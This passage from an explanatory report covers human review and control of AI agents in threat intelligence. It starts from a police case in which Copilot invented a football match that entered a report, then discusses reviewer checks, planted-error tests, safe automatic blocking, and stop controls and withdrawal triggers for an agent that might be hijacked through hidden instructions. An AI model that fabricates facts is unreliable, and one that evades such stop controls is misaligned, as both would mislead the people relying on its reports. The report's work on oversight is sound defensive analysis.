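People outside the force's chain of approval exposed the errors. In November 2025, The Sunday Times asked Dutch police about the force's account of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, and they did not recognise parts of it. On 1 December, MPs questioned Guildford about the West Ham match. Cooke's inspectors then collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, and one interviewee told them about Copilot.

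Reviewers outside the force could still miss errors. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, had reviewed its information on Amsterdam and raised no concerns with the committee in November. On 1 December he told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence. The journalists and inspectors did better because they compared the force's claims with the accounts of people who had been there.

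### Separating the AI error from the force's other failings

The fictitious match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the written report. The table shows four of them.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found | Known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never happened | Copilot |
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200 | Guildford called it a "professional assumption" |
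| More than 200 Maccabi supporters were linked to the Israeli armed forces | The report stated this as fact, but it was incorrect | Several sources run together |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Not established |

The figure of 5,000 may have come from a misunderstanding. Dutch police told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Nobody can confirm exactly what the Dutch police said, because West Midlands Police did not record the meeting and its officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

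The supposed match probably had little influence on the ban. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended the ban eight days before the written report introduced the match, and according to Cooke, the two oral briefings contained no material inaccuracies except one statement about burning flags. The national football policing unit, which reviewed the decision, identified the force's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point". But officers had known about the supposed match since September, and the group relied on the written report when it reconsidered the ban.

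The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and states that the gold commander's letter of 10 October contained some of this material. The committee doesn't publish the evidence or list every claim involved, so the public record doesn't show how much of the case against the supporters came from AI.

Other failings had nothing to do with AI. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment of the supporters. The force asked only Dutch police about Maccabi, although the club had played in other countries more recently. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. It also told the Safety Advisory Group far more about the danger from Maccabi supporters than about the danger to them,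 although it had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

Correcting the West Ham claim would not have fixed any of this. Checking each claim would have caught the river story, because official Dutch reports that the force had already read describe what really happened. But it would not have shown that evidence about threats to the supporters was missing. The Safety Advisory Group might have asked for that evidence, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough.

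The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The article also reports that inspectors want chief constables to add quality checks to AI-assisted intelligence. The Independent Office for Police Conduct said in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations are unproven, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

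### What expert reviewers add

A reviewer who knows the organisation can catch errors that no search would reveal. Someone at the hospital, for example, may know that the laboratory moved its website to a new hosting company last month. Experts also notice omissions. An analyst who has followed Group A for years may see that the draft doesn't mention its usual ransom note.

Chen and colleagues argue that Microsoft's workflow should keep experts involved because models often lack the expertise to handle complex details and struggle to tell correct information from incorrect. People also judge usefulness better than some automatic measures. In the Microsoft team's pilot test, a standard score based on shared wording favoured a sparse summary over the detailed one that analysts preferred.

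But experts miss things too. In Microsoft's router case, the analyst had missed the blank passwords that the agent found. An agent doesn't get tired after reading five articles, and an analyst may know which of the five authors to trust. Because they tend to fail in different ways, together they could catch more than either would alone.

That advantage shrinks if the analyst reads only the agent's draft. The analyst then sees the sources the agent selected, in the order it chose, and will tend to miss whatever it missed. Fluent prose makes this worse because it lacks the clumsy sentences and gaps that often show an editor where a human author was unsure. With 30 drafts to approve by the end of a shift, a reviewer may check only that each one looks complete. Many rules require human approval without addressing these problems. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct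 by using AI inappropriately* cites judicial advice that a person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output, but a signature proves only that the person approved it.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. London Assembly member Marina Ahmad argues in a report covered by LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* that officers become experts partly by going through evidence themselves. New officers who leave this work to AI may never learn to spot its mistakes. This is an opinion, but some evidence from medicine supports it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at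 the centres may explain some of the drop.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no clear difference.

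Threat intelligence involves both kinds of task, since an analyst writes a report and also decides whom to blame and what to block. Most of the experiments predate current agents and gave people a single recommendation with little chance to investigate it. A hospital analyst with the logs open can check an answer against them before accepting or rejecting it.

In a trial published in 2024 by Microsoft, which sells Security Copilot, experienced security analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant than without it. Comparing analysts with and without the assistant doesn't show whether it would have done better alone.

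Adding a human reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an agent's wrong claims but also makes some of the right ones wrong, perhaps by trusting an outdated memory over a new source. The table gives the share of claims that are wrong after review.

| Wrong claims before review | After review, if the reviewer spoils 3% of right claims | After review, if the reviewer spoils 0.5% |
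|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The first reviewer halves the errors of a poor agent, barely helps a decent one and nearly doubles the errors of a good one. The second reviewer catches no more mistakes than the first but improves all three agents' drafts by changing fewer correct claims. A reviewer can get closer to the second reviewer's results by changing a claim only when there is evidence against it, and otherwise only noting any doubts.

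These figures count every error equally, so they understate the value of a reviewer who introduces two wrong dates but stops the hospital from cutting off its laboratory. The hospitals' in-house test could measure that value by adding analysts who review the agent's drafts as a third group in its comparison of agents and analysts. Some drafts should contain planted errors of different severity, including a missing advisory. Without these, the test would show how often reviewers approve drafts, but not how often they should have rejected them.

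## Organising review, release and correction

How the hospital organises reviewers' work partly determines whether they improve an agent's drafts or make them worse. Little research addresses this directly. Palmieri and colleagues found that studies of AI in intelligence concentrate on collection and analysis and neglect verification, reporting and dissemination. The hospital therefore has to draw on software security, network defence and general research on human oversight.

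### Conditions for a meaningful review

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity to judge independently.

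For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs time, competence, access to the evidence, authority to reject and a record of finding errors. The hospital can check all five in practice instead of relying on its written procedure. The checks below draw on *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI models.

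| Condition | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the length of reviews with the time a competent person needs | Someone approves 40 claims in three minutes |
| Competence | Plant errors in drafts, and have reviewers work some cases without the agent | They find few of the errors |
| Evidence | Open a sample of past approvals and see what the reviewer had on screen | Passages or conflicts are missing |
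| Authority | Reject a harmless test block, then approve one and change the address | The rejected block goes ahead, or the changed one needs no new approval |
| Record of errors found | Compare corrections with the agent's known error rate | Hundreds of claims without a correction |

A reviewer's record means little until it covers many claims. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, errors are independent and the reviewer notices 60% of the errors they look at. The reviewer then has about a 62% chance of finding no errors in a 40-claim draft, but only about a 0.3% chance of finding none in 480 claims. A reviewer who finds none in 480 claims is probably not checking properly, unless the agent has improved.

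Frequent corrections don't prove that review is good either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, because the reviewer may be changing claims that were right. Somebody else should read a few corrections each month and decide whether they were justified.

A reviewer's authority also depends on more than formal permission. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists a reviewer's willingness to intervene and the harm caused by the delay among the factors that determine whether oversight works. A junior analyst who is allowed to reject a report may not dare to do so ten minutes before a board meeting. The hospital can ask when somebody last held up a report and how managers reacted.

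### How much review each action needs

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* bases the level of review on five properties of an action: the harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo the action, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important. The scheme is based on argument rather than trials, and each organisation has to set its own cut-offs. The hospital might apply the scheme as follows.

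| Action | Harm if wrong | Undoing it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add background to an alert | A few wasted minutes | Immediate | Spot checks afterwards |
| Block for one day an address nobody at the hospital has used | Usually none | Automatic | Limits set in advance, spot checks, and a person who can stop it |
| Block an address the hospital uses | Delayed test results | Quick, once somebody notices | A person approves each block |
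| Send a report to other hospitals | Others act on it | Incomplete, because recipients may pass it on | A person checks the important claims and approves release |
| Name a state as the attacker | Legal and diplomatic disputes | Practically impossible | People decide, and the agent only supplies evidence |
| Change the limits or the model | Affects every later action | Varies | A named senior person decides |

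Among the agent's own outputs, naming a state as the attacker gets the strictest treatment because a mistake is harmful and hard to retract, nobody can check the claim independently, and attackers can plant the evidence. Such a claim can also usually wait for review. When a decision can't wait for competent review, the hospital must choose between allowing automatic action within limits and allowing none.

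### Blocking addresses without approval

The second row of the table relies on an idea from network defence. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators*, calls an automatic action "low-regret" if it is very unlikely to disrupt anything even when the intelligence behind it is wrong. Software first removes known false positives and addresses that existing tools already block. It then searches the organisation's records and blocks any address that no user or machine has ever contacted. It runs further checks on the rest and passes unclear cases to a person. In earlier pilots by Frick's employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the search found no past contact for up to 99% of the indicators that weren't false positives.

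This method would let the hospital skip approval for most addresses, even though no practical test can show that the agent itself is reliable enough. The laboratory's address appears in the hospital's logs, so a person would decide about it however sure the agent was. A person would also decide about 203.0.113.7 if a hospital computer had contacted it, and should, because the contact might be a sign of infection. The method can still fail if the hospital takes on a new supplier whose address it blocked last week, so blocks should expire and staff need a quick way to lift them.

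Blocking addresses that nobody has contacted can still help, because attackers may use the same server against one victim after another. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that response time fell from about three days to under three minutes in a one-year pilot with four US states. One state blocked 270,000 attacks on the day their source first appeared. These are the laboratory's own figures, and it doesn't say what it counted as an attack.

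### What the reviewer should see

The display affects how well reviewers can check the items they receive. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, recommends giving reviewers evidence, citations, information about uncertainty and clear criteria, so that review doesn't become a formality. A screen for one claim in the hospital draft could contain the following.

| Part of the screen | Content |
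|---|---|
| Claim | Group A controlled 203.0.113.7 in August 2026 |
| Passage | "Malware that contacted 203.0.113.7 in August shares settings with Group A's tools, so we attribute the server to Group A." |
| Origin | Vendor B's investigation at one hospital, which three other pages repeat |
| Conflict | Vendor C attributes the intrusion to Group Z |
| Failed searches | No government advisory found, and no access to the hosting company's records |
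| Strongest alternative | Another gang copied Group A's malware settings |
| Effect of approval | The report goes to five hospitals, and no address is blocked |

If the passage appears directly under the claim, the reviewer can see within seconds that Vendor B inferred who controlled the server. Code can fill in the failed searches from the agent's search record. The strongest alternative should come from a separate search for evidence against the claim, because an agent that has just argued for Group A may offer only a weak one.

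Reviewers should be able to mark each claim as supported, unsupported, in need of rewording or impossible to judge. Without the last option, they will probably approve many claims they can't check.

The screen could also hide the agent's conclusion until the reviewer has recorded their own. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as by asking for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this approach for every action that needs approval, but if reading the evidence and writing down a view takes ten minutes, 50 reports would take more than eight hours. Using this step only for the five most serious attributions would take 50 minutes.

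For the most serious cases, the reviewer should start from the original question and the raw logs, so that the agent's omissions don't limit the reviewer's judgement.

### Dividing a day's work

If the agent writes 50 reports a day with 40 claims each, checking all 2,000 claims at one minute per claim would take about 33 hours. One reviewer working eight hours could check 480 claims, or 24%.

At an error rate of 2%, the reports contain 40 errors. A reviewer who checks 480 claims at random (24% of the total) and notices 60% of the errors in them would catch about six (40 × 0.24 × 0.6). If software sorts the claims so that the 480 checked contain 70% of the errors, the same reviewer would catch about 17 (40 × 0.7 × 0.6).

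| Method | Hours | Errors caught out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 random claims | 8 | 6 |
| 480 claims most likely to be wrong | 8 | 17 |
| All 2,000 claims at 14 seconds each, if detection falls to 20% | 8 | 8 |
| All 2,000 claims at one minute each | 33 | 24 |

Rushing through every claim would beat the sorted review only if the reviewer still noticed more than 42% of errors at 14 seconds each.

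The software could move a claim up the list if its passage doesn't clearly support it, if sources conflict, if the agent's answer changed between runs or if many other claims depend on it. It should also weight claims by the harm an error would do, as in the hospitals' in-house test. But the 70% is an assumption that the hospital has to test. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

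A reviewer can test the sorting by spending about 48 minutes a day checking random claims from the part it leaves out. If the sorting works as assumed, that part contains 12 errors in 1,520 claims, and the reviewer will catch roughly one a week. Catching one every day would mean that the sorting misses far more errors than expected.

Even with the sorted review, 23 errors get through each day. The hospital can reduce that number by asking for shorter reports. If each report had only the 20 claims its reader needs, the reviewer could check 48% of them.

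### Planting test errors

The 60% detection rate is also an assumption, which the hospital can test by planting known errors in drafts. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. In the sorted review, where the reviewer sees 28 real errors, that range means catching 10 to 23. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way takes about 90 planted errors, or nine weeks at two per working day.

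*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. But a planted error that ends up in a released report is worse than not testing reviewers. The following procedure makes this unlikely.

1. Lock the clean draft and plant the errors only in a separate review copy.
2. Record each change in a register that the reviewer can't see.
3. Keep the review copy out of the agent's document store, and away from any software that sends reports or blocks addresses.
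4. Reveal the planted errors as soon as the reviewer finishes.
5. Apply the reviewer's real corrections to the clean draft.
6. Have code compare the final version with the clean draft, and stop the release unless the reviewer has confirmed every difference.

Urgent reports should have no planted errors, because a reviewer might telephone another hospital about one before learning that it is false.

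Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A changed digit no longer matches the passage beside it, whereas an agent's own errors often repeat a mistake in the source or come from a plausible inference. It is also easy to leave omissions out of the test. The 60% estimate is therefore probably too high for the errors that matter most.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that can measure this gap. For reviewers, it is the share of the agent's own errors they miss divided by the share of planted errors they miss. If they miss 60% of the agent's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the sorted review catches about 11 errors instead of 17. To find the agent's own errors, a second team has to check some approved reports thoroughly. Those errors, including missing advisories, are good material for later tests.

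### When bad indicators reach customers

An error in a list of indicators can do damage within minutes, because firewalls act on the list without anyone reading it. Several security companies have published accounts of such errors. None of the companies named an AI agent as the cause, but an agent that supplied indicators automatically could do the same kind of damage.

On 6 March 2026, several outside feeds wrongly listed a domain behind res.cdn.office.net, which Microsoft uses to deliver files for Office. Palo Alto Networks' *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026), an incident report, states that the company's service classified the domain as phishing for 3 hours and 42 minutes, during which customers may have been unable to reach it. Agreement between the feeds did not prevent the error, and they may have agreed only because they shared a source. The company first posted about the incident on its status page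 more than three hours after the misclassification ended.

Correcting existing errors can take much longer than stopping new ones. According to Recorded Future's *Disruption to Indicator Risk Scoring* (2022), an update to a software library inflated the company's risk scores on 20 June 2022. The mistake affected about 5% or less of each default list and caused false alarms in customers' tools. Recorded Future stopped new errors by the next morning, but took a week to correct the web and IP addresses with high scores. It planned to test how new libraries affect scores and to reverse faulty updates sooner.

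The effect of an error also depends on how customers configure a feed. In January 2024, legitimate domains and addresses appeared in Infoblox's feeds, which affected customers who had set the feeds to block or redirect traffic (Infoblox, *BloxOne Threat Defense Cloud*, 2024). A hospital can run a new feed in logging mode for a few weeks to see what it would have blocked.

### Protecting shared services

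An allowlist names the addresses and domains that software must not block automatically. It is needed because threat feeds can list harmless ones. Security Boulevard's *an ioc carol a chorus of chaos* (2024), a vendor's blog post, reports that five feeds listed 208.67.222.222, which belongs to Cisco's security service Umbrella. In another feed, six of 11 addresses were harmless but produced 26,974 false alarms.

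The hospital's allowlist should cover the laboratory, its suppliers, its cloud services and the servers that translate domain names into addresses. In the Microsoft case, an entry for res.cdn.office.net alone might not have helped, because the feeds listed a different name behind it. Software should therefore look up the names and addresses behind each entry and protect those too.

Attackers also use legitimate services, so an allowlist should prevent automatic blocking but not the warning. Frick would send an allowlisted address to an analyst unless it is clearly a false positive. The analyst can then look for something narrower to block, such as one malicious page on the laboratory's website.

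In *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021), a companion paper for groups that share threat data, Frick suggests that the group keep an allowlist for its whole sector. He suggests further signs that a block is safe, such as a recently registered domain or an address that has hosted only one or two domains. The group should send these reasons with each indicator, so that a hospital can see that "low-regret" describes the block's likely effect and does not mean the address has been proven malicious.

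### Expiry dates

A correct indicator can also become misleading over time, as when an intruder's old address is reassigned to a laboratory. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) advises removing indicators from detection when their useful life ends. That lifespan depends on the type of indicator, since an old file hash causes almost no false alarms but an old address may cause many.

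Companies disagree about how readily to discard old indicators. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* argues that monitoring too many makes real detections easier to overlook, because analysts tire of false alarms. Dragos' *End of Life of an Indicator of Compromise (IOC)* favours keeping indicators where possible, and describes a group that moved its servers six times in a week and then returned to known ones. But Dragos still advises treating IP addresses as if they expire.

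The hospital can satisfy both concerns by giving each indicator separate end dates for blocking, alerting and storage. Paine and colleagues note that software can lower an indicator's confidence gradually. Suppose an address starts with a score of 80 that halves every week, and the hospital blocks it above 60 and sends alerts about it above 20. The block ends after about three days and the alerts after two weeks, while the address stays in the archive for searches of old logs. The hospital would have to adjust these example numbers to its own false alarms.

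A new observation of malicious activity should restart an indicator's expiry period, but another feed's copy of the old entry should not, because circular reporting could then keep an outdated indicator in use for years.

### Withdrawing a claim

Expiry deals with information that was once right. If a released claim was wrong from the start, the hospital has to withdraw it and reverse whatever people or software did because of it.

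The STIX exchange format lets an object's creator mark it as revoked. According to *3.4 Versioning*, a section of the STIX 2.0 text, only the creator can do this, and revocation is permanent and covers all earlier versions. The text does not specify how recipients' software should treat revoked data. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) keeps "revoked" as an optional property.

The hospital can therefore revoke its own indicators but not Vendor B's. It can only ignore those locally and ask Vendor B to correct them. It also can't assume that another hospital's firewall will lift a block after receiving a revocation. The hospitals should test this in advance by sharing and revoking a harmless test indicator. Because revocation is permanent, an end date is better for an address that has only gone stale.

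Other objects may depend on the incorrect one. Software can find them through STIX's "derived-from" relationship if whoever created them recorded the link. A person then has to decide which are still valid, since other evidence may support some of them.

Deleting a bad entry makes it harder to explain past decisions and easier for an agent to add the same entry again. In a 2015 discussion on an OASIS mailing list, one participant gave "Google.com" as a real example of a bad indicator and noted that some organisations may need to keep a record of such entries for their regulators.

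The hospital should also record who received each version of a report, so that it can send them all a correction they can act on. For example, it could write: "In our report of 5 October, we wrongly advised blocking 203.0.113.7, which a laboratory has used since September. Please lift any block, confirm that you have done so, and tell anyone to whom you sent the report. The file hashes in the report are unaffected." Somebody should telephone any hospital that does not confirm.

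Lifting a mistaken block may not reverse all the damage. When a faulty update made Microsoft Defender flag DigiCert certificates as malware in spring 2026, some Windows systems lost certificates they need to recognise trusted websites and software. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that IT teams had to work out whether they were facing a real attack. *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026) reports DigiCert as saying that the corrected update should restore the certificates automatically. A correction should tell recipients what to restore and how to check that the restoration worked.

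Some databases only relay other companies' verdicts. Google Threat Intelligence's *False Positive Contacts* explains that the service can't change these verdicts, so the hospital or the laboratory would have to contact each company that lists the address.

### Keeping the agent from citing its own mistake

After a correction, the agent may still find the old claim in the hospital's archive, or in another hospital's report that repeated it. It could then present the mistake as a new finding with two sources.

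To prevent this, the hospital should label the agent's own reports as products, which can lead the agent to sources but never count as evidence. It should also keep a register of withdrawn claims, with the reason for each. Code can compare new drafts with the register and send any match to a person for review. The register should not ban a claim outright, because new evidence could show that it was true.

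The correction notice contains the false statement, so an agent that retrieves only part of the notice may read "blocking 203.0.113.7" without the word "wrongly". The software should attach the claim's status to every passage it returns. Finally, somebody should rerun the original question, as they should after removing a planted source.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The hospital should widen the agent's authority for one type of action at a time. Good performance at adding background to alerts is weak evidence that it can block addresses safely. Before the agent may block unused addresses by itself, the hospital could require that:

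- staff have practised lifting blocks, and can do so within an agreed time
- the check against past use and the allowlist runs in ordinary code that the agent can't change
- the agent has passed tests with planted false pages and hidden instructions
- the agent has proposed 300 blocks without acting on them, and none would have cut off a service in use
- a named person outside the team that runs the agent accepts the remaining risk.

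At ten proposals a day, the trial takes a month. Even if it finds no harmful blocks, the true rate could still be about 1%, as with 300 claims checked without an error. At that rate, there would be about one harmful block every ten days, so the hospital has to be able to tolerate a one-day block on a service. The proposals should also come from many feeds, so that the tests are reasonably independent.

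Withdrawal needs clear triggers as well, since people may hesitate to switch off a system that has saved them work. The agent should go back to asking for approval if:

- a block cuts off a service in use
- the number of blocks in an hour far exceeds the usual number
- its model, instructions or main feeds change
- reviewers find fewer planted errors than the agreed minimum
- a drill shows that staff can't stop the agent in time.

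Ordinary code can enforce the limit on blocks, and this limit would also contain the damage from a faulty feed. The stop control should run on separate software, because an attacker who has taken over the agent may also control any check that relies on the same model. Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only the person who accepted the risk should be able to restore its authority, after the cause is clear and the tests have been repeated.

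Rechecking past approvals takes work, and if the queue grew too long to clear, reviewers would go back to approving items without properly checking them. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which blocks it will drop when reviewers run out of time. It should also have analysts regularly investigate some cases without the agent, so that they can still do the work when the agent is off.
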